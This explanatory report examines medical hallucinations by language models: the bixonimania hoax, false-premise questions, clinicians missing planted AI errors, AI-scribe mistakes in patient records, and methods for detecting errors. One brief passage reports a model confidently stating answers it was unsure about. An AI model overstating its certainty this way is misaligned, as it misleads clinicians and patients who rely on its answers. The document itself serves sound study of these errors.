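Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, planted a falsehood on the web instead of in a question. She and her team invented bixonimania, a condition said to cause sore, discoloured eyelids after too much screen time. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, in early 2024 they published two blog posts about it and two papers on a preprint server.

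The team made the hoax obvious to anyone who read the papers. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". In the acknowledgements, the team thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and they listed the Lord of the Rings among the funders. At least one paper includes a statement that all of it is made up.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot nevertheless called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Some of these answers followed questions that named the disease, but others followed questions about discoloured eyelids that didn't mention it.

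In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania, the made-up disease, only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. A peer-reviewed journal then published an article that cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which she believes made it look more credible to the models. The preprint server has since removed both preprints.

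Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show her students how text from the web ends up in a model's training data. But some of the chatbots probably found the pages through a live web search, in which case retrieval introduced the error. Only a few months passed between the first posts and the April answers, and developers usually need longer than that to collect text, train a model and release it.

Whether the answers were hallucinations depends on which page the chatbot used. If it used a blog post that presented the disease as real, it accurately repeated a false source, as a scribe does when it records a patient's mistake, and only a better choice of sources would have prevented the error. If it used a paper whose text stated that it was made up, its answer contradicted its source, and a more careful reading would have prevented the error.

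The experiment shows how easily a false source can come to look like evidence. Once the journal article appeared, someone checking a chatbot's answer could have found a citation in the peer-reviewed literature to support it. The experiment does not measure how often this happens.

### Going along with a falsehood

Accepting a false premise differs from inventing a fact unprompted because the falsehood is already in the text that the model continues. The premise is part of x in the answer's probability, P(answer | x), and it raises the probability of every continuation that takes it for granted. People who write "the treatment of" followed by the name of a disease nearly always go on to describe a treatment, and rarely say that the disease doesn't exist.

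A model that lacks an ordinary fact can say "I don't know", but that is not enough when the question contains a falsehood. If someone asks about the fictitious Helkand Disease, "I don't know how doctors treat Helkand Disease" is honest but leaves the reader believing the disease exists. A good answer has to challenge the premise, for example by saying that no such disease appears in the medical literature. A model could therefore abstain well on ordinary factual questions and still handle false premises badly.

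More medical knowledge helps a model catch only some false premises. A model that knows diseases thoroughly could work out that Helkand Disease doesn't exist. But medical knowledge can't show that the AI-written note for a patient with chest pain invented an aspirin allergy. If a doctor gives a model that note and asks what to prescribe instead of aspirin, every sentence of the answer may be pharmacologically correct even though the patient has no such allergy. To find the error, someone has to go back to the recording or ask the patient.

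Researchers often introduce false premises without noticing. A form with a field for a dropout figure or a dementia score implies that the source contains one, and models often fill in the field even when the source has none. An investigator may also ask what a drug's phase 3 trial found without knowing that nobody has run one.

How much all this matters in practice depends on how many questions contain a falsehood. Let q be that share, a the rate at which the model goes along with falsehoods, and u its hallucination rate on sound questions. The overall rate is then

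q × a + (1 − q) × u.

Suppose a model hallucinates on 65% of questions that contain a falsehood, as GPT-5 did without a warning, and on 2% of other questions. If 1% of questions contain a falsehood, the overall hallucination rate is 2.6%. If 10% do, the overall rate is 8.3%, and false premises account for more than three quarters of the hallucinations. The experiments above measured how often models hallucinate when a question contains a falsehood, but not how often questions contain one in practice. A hospital that feeds AI-written notes into other AI tools would need to know both, because errors in the notes become false premises for the next model.

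### Recent models on ordinary questions

The 1.9% rate for answers about hip disease comes from *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The team tested six models on osteonecrosis of the femoral head, in which bone at the top of the thigh dies and may collapse. They drew on guidelines, search trends and social media to write 36 questions that patients might ask, and put each one to every model in English and in Chinese, with search on. They had collected all the answers by August 1, 2026. Two specialists scored the answers without knowing which model had written them.

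| Model | English answers with a hallucination (of 36) | Chinese answers with a hallucination (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0 | 1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 1 | 0 |

These numbers are too small to rank the models, and the differences between the models were not statistically significant. Even Gemini's clean record over 72 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since.

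Cao and colleagues defined a hallucination as a factual claim that their reference guidelines contradicted or could not substantiate. Long answers usually contain many details that no guideline covers, so the specialists probably didn't count every unsubstantiated claim as a hallucination. Omissions were more common than hallucinations. The specialists found minor safety-related omissions in 24 answers, 8 in English and 16 in Chinese, but considered no answer more seriously unsafe.

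The questions were also easy ones, about a single well-documented disease and without planted errors. On the deliberately difficult prompts in Pan and colleagues' study, hallucination rates exceeded 74% in widely used models. The 15 models in that study had a median accuracy above 80% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Most of the gap between 1.9% and 74% probably comes from the choice of questions and the definition of hallucination, since Pan's seven categories include failures to follow instructions. Pan's team also tested older models and used an AI system as the judge.

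A correct answer can also come with false references. According to *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 outscored the average senior resident on a postgraduate orthopaedic exam, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, and this happened with both correct and incorrect answers. A trainee who only checked the answers against the key would have missed these errors.

More capable models don't necessarily show when they are unsure, either. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found what it called a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

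### More accurate, but worse when it lacks the answer

A model can become more accurate and still hallucinate more often on the questions it can't answer. In the invented example below, three models are given the same 1,000 medical questions, without search.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 750 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 225 | 90 |
| "I don't know" | 300 | 25 | 10 |
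| Accuracy | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 10% | 22.5% | 9% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 90% | 90% |

The last row is W/(W + U), where W is the number of wrong answers and U is the number of "I don't know" responses. It only approximates how often a model hallucinates when it lacks the answer, because models sometimes get a question wrong despite having learned the fact. Model B is more accurate than A but gives more than twice as many wrong answers. Model C scores best on every measure except the last.

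That exception matters when the questions get harder. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 questions about very rare diseases, and each model can answer only 100 of them. If the models behave as before on the other 900, A gives 225 wrong answers and C gives 810. C, which made the fewest errors on the first set, now makes more than three times as many as A.

Real models can differ this much. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But when they didn't answer correctly, o4-mini gave a wrong answer 97% of the time and GPT-5-mini 25% of the time.

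Some developers now report a net score, which penalises guessing. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a commentator's summary of one such set of tests, explains that graders mark each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain, then subtract the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones. In the example, A would score 500 and B 525, so B would still score higher. If graders subtracted three points for each wrong answer instead of one, A would score 300 and B only 75. The penalty reflects how much harm a wrong answer does, so one that suits trivia may be far too low for questions about drug doses.

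A net score can also hide a change in behaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score is slightly lower because the additional incorrect answers slightly outnumbered the additional correct ones. Someone who can check every answer might prefer the newer model because it gives more correct ones, but the older model would be safer for a program that copies answers into a research database without checking them.

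## Do clinicians notice invented statements, and have patients been harmed?

Clinicians notice some invented statements but miss many. False entries in records have distressed patients, and at least one patient was invited to a screening he didn't need.

Hospitals and vendors usually respond to worries about hallucination by saying that a clinician reviews the output. In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) note that this protects patients only if the review happens and the reviewer can catch errors. They argue that published studies of AI scribes don't show that either condition is met, because most measure time saved and workload. Much of the evidence on detection therefore comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors and see who notices them.

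### Eighty ratings of AI-written abstracts

*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes one such experiment, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, which tested whether doctors can spot false research findings. Twenty emergency physicians and trauma surgeons at four German hospitals each read four abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and the other half made deliberately false claims with plausible explanations. The doctors rated each abstract and said whether they would act on it.

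| | Would act on it | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| True abstracts (40 ratings) | 31 | 9 |
| False abstracts (40 ratings) | 23 | 17 |

Yesil concludes that the doctors accepted false abstracts almost as often as true ones. This conclusion is slightly overstated, since the rates were 58% for false abstracts and 78% for true ones, but the sample is so small that chance could explain the difference. The odds of acting on a true abstract were 2.55 times those of acting on a false one (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 6.73). The doctors also gave true and false abstracts similar scores for accuracy (3.15 and 2.88, respectively) and almost identical scores for structure and grammar.

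The doctors who declined to act on a false abstract may not have noticed the falsehood. They also declined to act on nine true abstracts, perhaps because they found the evidence thin or irrelevant to their work. The study measured what doctors said they would do, and its falsehoods were planted, so it can't show how they would treat false statements a model makes by accident.

Taken at face value, the figures suggest that doctors' judgments only slightly reduce the share of false abstracts among those they act on. If 5 of every 100 abstracts were false, doctors who behaved like these would act on about 74 of the 95 true abstracts and 3 of the 5 false ones. Of the abstracts they acted on, 3.8% would be false, compared with 5% of all abstracts.

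### Doctors given wrong advice

Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is older than language models. The clearest evidence that it affects doctors who use these models comes from a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For 22 of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

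Assessors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, a gap of 18.3 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If the planted errors didn't lower scores on the other three cases, the overall gap of 18.3 points implies a gap of about 37 points on the cases with errors. The trial compared flawed advice with good advice, though, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without AI.

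A simulated diagnostic study compared the accuracy of 223 health professionals with and without AI advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds), while incorrect advice pushed accuracy below the professionals' unaided level.

Experience helps clinicians notice AI errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

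| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The planted errors in this study were far more frequent than major hallucinations are in most AI-written notes. This could make the results look worse than ordinary practice, because wrong suggestions came up more often, or better, because someone who sees an error every few cases has more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one a week.

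Physicians may also sense that a model's response is wrong but be unable to correct it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered a case, saw a model's response and answered again. They were much more likely to rate the response badly when it was biased, yet their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not help. An unchanged answer could mean that a physician sensibly ignored the model. The odds ratio of 46 is also extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval from 6 to 5,868.

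### Why a false sentence gets through

A language model's mistakes are hard for a reviewer to spot because they appear in normal sentences, while speech-recognition software often leaves odd words behind. Raka and colleagues add that a doctor who writes a note has to recall the visit and decide what mattered, whereas one given a fluent draft is tempted to accept it quickly.

Doctors also have little time to check drafts. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026), a survey of British GPs, found that 92 of the 141 who used a scribe saw at least 26 patients a day. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other health care, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, editing 26 notes would take nearly two hours.

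Some of that time replaces writing that the doctor would have done anyway. But in a study of 8,581 American clinicians cited by Raka and colleagues, those who adopted scribes saved an average of only 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time. For a doctor with 26 patients in that time, an extra half-minute of checking per note would use up the saving.

A proper check also requires going back to the source. To confirm that a patient denied having a cough, a clinician has to find that moment in the recording or transcript, and replaying a recording takes as long as the consultation did. A doctor checking an abstract would have to open the full paper and perhaps the papers it cites. Most clinicians rely on memory instead of replaying the consultation, and using an AI scribe may weaken that memory. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* relays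 reports from clinicians who did not recognise their own notes, or did not remember the patient at the next visit.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that users defer more readily to AI output as it becomes harder to verify. It adds that explanations from the AI don't reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

### Where review works

*For the record* cites a study of speech-recognition notes in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The same reviewers would probably catch fewer of an AI scribe's errors, because plausible inventions are harder to spot than garbled words.

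Clinicians change the substance of AI-written drafts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts of 200 notes at a Californian medical centre with their final versions. Of 713 edits, 40.0% concerned tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses, with some edits counted in more than one category. Only 7.2% changed the tone or the degree of certainty. Clinicians removed symptoms that nothing in the visit supported and corrected drug names.

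This is good evidence that many clinicians read the drafts with some care, but it can't show how much they missed. Every note in the sample contained at least one edit. The researchers compared each draft with the final note, not with the recording, so an invented symptom left in the final note would look correct. Many of the edits added detail that the draft lacked, such as a dose or the timing of a test, so they weren't all corrections.

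In Blease's survey of GPs, about 44% of the scribe users said they found errors in 10–30% of their notes. 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes, while 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. Taylor and colleagues found even wider variation in the records of the scribe's vendor, where individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average. Some of this variation reflects taste and specialty, but a clinic's average is still a poor guide to how carefully any one doctor checks.

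Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reported in 2024 that 58% of GPT-4's draft replies to patients' messages were acceptable without editing and that 7% would have been unsafe if sent as they were. How many unsafe drafts reach patients depends on what doctors do with them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few AI drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used before sending them.

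That is reassuring about safety, but the review found that the tool did not save time consistently. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. If correcting a draft takes longer than writing a reply, doctors will either stop using the drafts or correct them less carefully.

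The vendor study by Bergman and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many hallucinations doctors miss in ordinary use. Unaided clinicians found errors in only about a quarter as many notes as an automated reviewer did. If the reviewer was always right, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the notes with errors. The reviewer was probably sometimes wrong, so the true share could be much lower.

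### What patients have found

When a clinician misses an error, the patient may be the next person able to spot it. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026) gives several examples. Healthwatch England, a statutory body that represents patients, began the research after people told its local branches that AI scribes were causing errors in their records.

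Healthwatch collected 44 stories through a short survey open to anyone. One respondent, who worked in health care, noticed that a summary gave a wrong diagnosis. The service eventually corrected it but told the patient it was a typo, and the patient described the experience as very traumatising. Another respondent, who has a communication disability, read notes in the NHS app that didn't match what they remembered or had meant to say. One patient, however, found a clinic letter more accurate than some earlier ones.

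Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, relays further cases from the *Guardian* report:

- A patient was told of demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis, because the scribe had dropped a word from a result that read "null demyelination".
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to ask for a repeat prescription of migraine medication.
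- A note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

These stories show what can go wrong, but not how often, because people with a complaint are more likely to answer such a survey. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do.

Healthwatch commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults. Of the 2,795 who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware that anyone had used an AI scribe. Many of their clinicians presumably hadn't used one, but a patient who doesn't know about a scribe has less reason to look for its errors.

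Patients know whether they take Prozac, but they may not know whether a dose is right or whether medical advice is sound. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants could not reliably distinguish a model's answers from doctors' answers. They rated AI answers that physicians had labelled inaccurate about as highly as the doctors' answers.

### Errors that people acted on

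An error in a record can cause medical harm only if someone relies on it, and even then it may only waste an appointment. The reported cases differ in how far the error got toward causing medical harm.

*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes an error that a patient found before anyone based treatment on it. Rebecca Green, an Australian, had agreed to AI transcription at her first appointment with a urologist. After surgery for kidney stones, she read a letter to her family doctor that said she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms, which she had never taken. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that the letter could affect her case. The urologist apologised and corrected it.

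The letter went further than a false entry under "drug use" and suggested that the mushrooms might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. A doctor who accepted that explanation might have stopped looking for the real cause. The scribe's language model may not have invented the claim. The urologist could not establish how it got into the letter and thought it came from an error in dictation or transcription.

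In a British case, an invented diagnosis led to a patient being invited to a diabetes screening. Fortune (2025) reviewed the records of the NHS patient, whose GP practice used an AI tool called Annie. The tool's summary falsely listed type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses. It also described him as arriving with chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from heart disease, though he had neither symptom. The source of the document was given as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City", which looks like template filler and should have alerted anyone who read it carefully.

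The patient who heard about demyelination was also affected by an error, since a false diagnosis of that kind can cause serious distress. None of these accounts describes a physical injury, but that is weak evidence that injuries don't happen. To link an injury to a hallucination, someone has to notice the false entry, trace it to the AI tool and show that it changed the treatment. Green's urologist couldn't trace the entry to the tool even with the patient and the letter in front of her.

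Researchers have seldom looked for injuries to patients either. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review in *The Lancet Digital Health* of 52 studies of AI scribes. Only four were randomised trials, and hardly any study in routine care tracked errors systematically or graded the harm they caused.

Errors by an older technology have led to unnecessary treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease, cites a study in which automated readings of heart tracings wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. Drugs that prevent clots can cause serious bleeding.

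### Inventions and omissions

The studies that grade harm usually estimate what an error could do if nobody corrected it. Taylor's physicians used a scale from 0 to 5. An invented instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain scored 4, as did a false statement that a patient had diabetes. Omitting a CT scan that the clinician had discussed scored 5. Of the 356 drafts, 19 (5.3%) contained an error of some kind that scored 4 or 5.

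Hallucinations were serious more often than omissions were. Nine of the 41 drafts with a hallucination (22%) received a 4 or 5 for it, compared with 7 of the 64 with an omission (11%). Omissions were more common, so the two kinds of error produced similar numbers of dangerous drafts. Asgari also found that hallucinations were serious more often and omissions were more common, but there major omissions clearly outnumbered major hallucinations.

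The difference probably comes in part from how each team looked for omissions. Asgari's doctors went through the transcript sentence by sentence, while Taylor's physicians had to remember what they would have written and so would not notice a missing detail they had forgotten. A clinic that counts only the errors its doctors report will therefore tend to underestimate the harm from omissions.

In Blease's survey, 52% of GPs who used scribes rated the errors insignificant or minor, while 14% (20 GPs) rated them significant to critical. Scribe users encountered errors most often when several people were in the room, when the patient had a complex history or when the patient's first language wasn't English. These GPs were early adopters and could only rate the errors they had noticed.

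### How many errors reach a patient's care?

A simple calculation links the rates in notes to what happens to patients. Let m be the number of major hallucinations per draft, s the share of them that the clinician misses and a the share of missed ones that someone later acts on. The number acted on per note is then

m × s × a.

The table gives a low and a high value for each to show how wide the uncertainty is. These values are assumptions drawn from very different studies.

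| | Low | High | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| m, major hallucinations per draft | 0.025 | 0.19 | Taylor's physicians; Asgari's doctors |
| s, share missed | 0.12 | 0.75 | Reviewed speech-recognition notes (7.8 ÷ 63.6); Bergman's comparison |
| a, share of missed errors acted on | 0.01 | 0.4 | A guess; the heart tracings (10 ÷ 25) |

The low values give 3 acted-on errors per 100,000 notes, and the high values give 5,700. Taylor's pilot produced 7,545 notes, so the high estimate would mean about 430 such errors in two months, or 14 for each physician. Someone would very likely have noticed. At the low estimate, the pilot most likely had none.

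The share acted on, a, is by far the least known factor. Its high value is 40 times its low one, compared with about 8 times for m and 6 times for s. No measurement supports the low value, and the high one comes from a setting where the machine's output was itself the diagnosis, whereas many lines in a clinical note don't affect any later decision. To measure a for notes, researchers would have to find false statements in signed notes and follow the patients to see which statements affected their care.

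Estimating injuries would require a fourth factor, the share of acted-on errors that hurt someone. That share must vary enormously, because the errors range from an unnecessary screening invitation, which wastes a morning, to an unnecessary anticoagulant, which can cause a fatal bleed.

Multiplying averages can also underestimate how many errors are missed and then acted on, because a believable error is more likely both to get past the clinician and to persuade the next reader. Suppose that half of all errors are obvious, with s and a both at 0.1, and half are believable, with s at 0.9 and a at 0.5. The averages are 0.5 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.15. The true share is (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ÷ 2, or 0.23, which is about 50% higher. Severity could have the opposite effect if clinicians check doses and diagnoses more carefully than the rest of the note.

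Research that uses records as data relies on nearly every entry in the fields under study, including any that are invented. A doctor may never look at an old smoking history, but a researcher who extracts smoking status from 10,000 records uses every entry, and the patients aren't there to correct mistakes.

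## What detects or reduces hallucinations?

The most reliable way to detect a hallucination is to compare each claim with its source, and AI programs can now do this about as well as individual clinicians. Retrieval, better prompts, different training and multi-step systems can all reduce hallucination, but none eliminates it, and most take extra time or lose some correct answers.

### Checking each claim against the source

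Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a program that checks summaries of hospital stays against the patient's record. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into short claims, such as "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock."
2. It splits the notes in the patient's record into short facts in the same way.
3. For each claim, a search finds the most relevant facts, up to 50 of them.
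4. The model compares the claim with those facts and labels it supported, not supported or not addressed.

The program rejected the claim that the patient was intubated because of septic shock. According to the nursing notes, he was intubated for a planned procedure. A busy reader could easily miss this error, since the patient did have septic shock and doctors did intubate him.

To test the program, 25 clinicians labelled statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority usually decided the reference label. According to Fox and colleagues, the program's best set-up in the published version of the study agreed with the clinicians on 93.2% of statements in AI-written summaries. The preprint reported 92.7%, compared with 88.5% agreement between clinicians, and suggested that the program checks facts better than the average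 clinician.

That comparison favours the program, because it was compared with the clinicians' consensus while the clinicians were compared with each other. Suppose that there are only two labels and that each clinician independently picks the wrong one with probability e. Two clinicians then agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e².

This equals 0.885 when e is about 0.06, so one clinician would match the correct label about 94% of the time. By this estimate, the program is about as good as a single clinician, which is still useful.

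A checker with high overall agreement can also still miss many false statements, because most statements are true. In a sample summary from the preprint, the program approved 27 of 30 claims. If those verdicts were right, a program that approved everything would have scored 90%. Clinicians also disagree most about the statements that may be false. Their agreement was only 34% on claims from AI-written summaries that at least one of them had labelled "not supported", although choosing claims this way also selects for disagreement.

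The main advantage of an automatic checker is speed. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on the labels, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. At that pace, one person would need over an hour to check the 28 claims in a typical AI-written summary, which is only 164 words long. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in health care, cites figures of 22 seconds for a model and about 10 minutes for a physician to rate the quality of a summary.

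The program treats everything in the record as true, so it would approve a summary that repeats an old misdiagnosis. It can also create errors when it splits sentences. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions the tests had not found. The program turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye.

### Finding what is missing

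A checker that starts from the summary can't detect what the summary leaves out. Fox and colleagues found that AI judges performed near chance on omissions when comparing each flawed note with a corrected copy, which a clinic wouldn't have.

When it had only one note to judge, the best ordinary design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, so its warnings are almost useless for detecting omissions. In a separate set of texts labelled by physicians, the same design caught 51.3% of false statements at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

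Asking the judge to look for omissions as well made it flag more texts, but did not make it better at telling flawed texts from correct ones. On the physicians' texts, which contained no omissions, the added request raised the share of flawed texts flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, but also raised the share of correct texts flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%.

Fox and colleagues explain that when a note omits a fact, the judge has no text to examine. Their remedy is to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. They tested this both as one long prompt and as a series of separate checks.

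| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List and check in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| List, then check each fact separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |

In the scribe audit, 15.4% of notes had an omission. At that rate, 154 of every 1,000 notes would be incomplete. The single prompt would correctly flag about 57 of them and wrongly flag about 52 complete notes. The separate checks would correctly flag 38 and wrongly flag 23. They cost roughly ten times as much when each consultation produces one note, but they show the clinician which fact is missing. Both methods would miss most of the incomplete notes, and both failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note. The cut-offs that worked on the test notes did not work on real scribe notes, so a clinic would have to set its own.

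People seem to miss incorrect information and omissions about equally often. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors of each kind.

### Asking the same question several times

If a model is guessing, its answer will often change when someone repeats the question. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure called semantic entropy in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The method collects several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing, so "20 mg" and "twenty milligrams" belong together. In its simplest form, the semantic entropy is

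H = −Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the share of answers in group c.

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times for the maximum daily dose of a drug. Six answers mean 20 mg, three mean 40 mg and one means 10 mg. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten different doses would give ln 10, or about 2.30. The researcher could, for example, send every answer with an entropy above 0.5 to a pharmacist.

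In tests on several question sets, including biomedical ones, semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a correct one about 79% of the time. A similar measure that ignored meaning, and so treated every rewording as a different answer, did so about 69% of the time.

The method misses errors that a model repeats. If the correct dose is 20 mg and the model answers 40 mg all ten times, the entropy is 0 and the method doesn't flag the answer. This can happen when a mistake was common in the training text. It would also happen with the misprint in the invented migraine report, because a model that copies the report accurately will answer 50 mg every time. *HACK* found that small models can be highly certain of a substantial share of their wrong answers.

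Semantic entropy can also raise false alarms because, as Huang points out in *Hallucinations of Large Language Models in Medical Environments*, a clinical question can have several valid answers. Long texts are even harder to compare, because two accurate summaries of the same record may include different facts. Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

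The simpler safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tried, asking twice and abstaining if the answers differ, costs less but also loses some correct answers.

### Looking up references

A program can check whether a cited paper exists by looking up its identifier and comparing the title, authors and year with those in the reference. If they don't match, or the reference has no identifier, the program can search for the title in several databases.

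The comparison is necessary because a program that only checked whether the identifier worked would have passed most of the faulty references in the cardiology reviews that Shin and colleagues tested.

Even a perfect lookup can't show that a paper supports the claim. For every 1,000 citations like those in Jeong's study, a lookup would catch 7 citations but miss about 105 to 158 unsupported claims, which someone could find only by reading the papers.

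Lookups also flag real books, reports and obscure papers that the databases don't cover, so an author who automatically deletes every unmatched reference will lose some genuine ones. Lookups can miss invented papers too, since Google Scholar can list an invented paper because other papers have cited it.

### How retrieval fails

Retrieval can reduce fabrication, as OpenEvidence's lack of invented papers suggests, but only if the search finds the right passage and the model uses it correctly.

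Chung and colleagues' experiments show how much depends on the search. They varied the number of facts it returned for each claim, while the model, the claims and the records stayed the same:

| Facts retrieved per claim | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|
| 5 | 70.9% |
| 10 | 77.3% |
| 25 | 85.3% |
| 50 | 88.8% |

With five facts, the program often lacked evidence it needed that was in the record. Limiting the search to the current hospital stay also lowered agreement, from 88.8% to 83.6% with 50 facts. A research assistant who uses retrieval to find a patient's old diagnoses could miss them in the same way, so "not found" may only mean that the search stopped too early.

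A model can also misuse the right passage. In one of the preprint's examples, the claim was that a patient's altered mental state came from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. When the program listed the retrieved facts by relevance, the model rejected the claim because doctors had blamed an infection. When the program listed the same facts by date, the model accepted the claim, citing a nurse's note that the patient had taken Ambien. The note didn't mention any effect on his mental state, so it didn't support the claim.

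Chung and colleagues conclude that the order of the facts made little difference overall. That may be true on average, but the order could still affect a single verdict, which matters to someone who depends on it.

Retrieval can introduce an error if the search finds a false source, as probably happened when chatbots described the invented disease bixonimania. It also slows answers, and a model told to use only the retrieved documents will leave out correct information that the search missed.

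### Allowing "not mentioned"

A prompt can reduce hallucinations by specifying what the model should write when the source lacks an item. The Taiwanese project in *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* did this for six sections of its handover notes. For example, if a patient had no recent operation on file, the model was instructed to write "No surgical records available."

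But the model may also use the phrase when the information is there, replacing a possible hallucination with an omission. The hospitals didn't measure either effect.

Anyone testing such a prompt therefore needs documents both with and without the item. In the dementia study by Zhang, Jethani and colleagues, GPT-4 wrongly left the score blank in 1 of the 595 notes that contained a score, but invented 39 scores for notes that had none. It could have left the score blank much more often before the missed scores outnumbered the invented ones.

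Adding a single general warning to the prompt made GPT-5 far less likely to accept an invented medical detail. Changes to the prompt also strongly affected the number of major hallucinations in the notes that Asgari and colleagues tested. The same wording may not work for another task.

### Taking the task away from the model

The Taiwanese developers' model had invented average temperatures. They decided that neither stricter prompts nor review by nurses made it safe enough for vital signs, so they displayed the recorded values directly.

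A language model can't invent a temperature if it doesn't write the temperature. The nurses lost no information, because the hospital's system already stored the values in a structured form. Someone may still have typed a reading wrongly, but displaying it adds no new error.

After the hospitals introduced the handover system, the average time to complete a handover document fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes to 1.2–2.5 minutes, depending on the hospital and shift. The comparison used only one month of earlier data. Nurses revised between 51% and 86% of the drafts, but the reasons were not recorded, so the number of remaining errors can't be determined from these figures.

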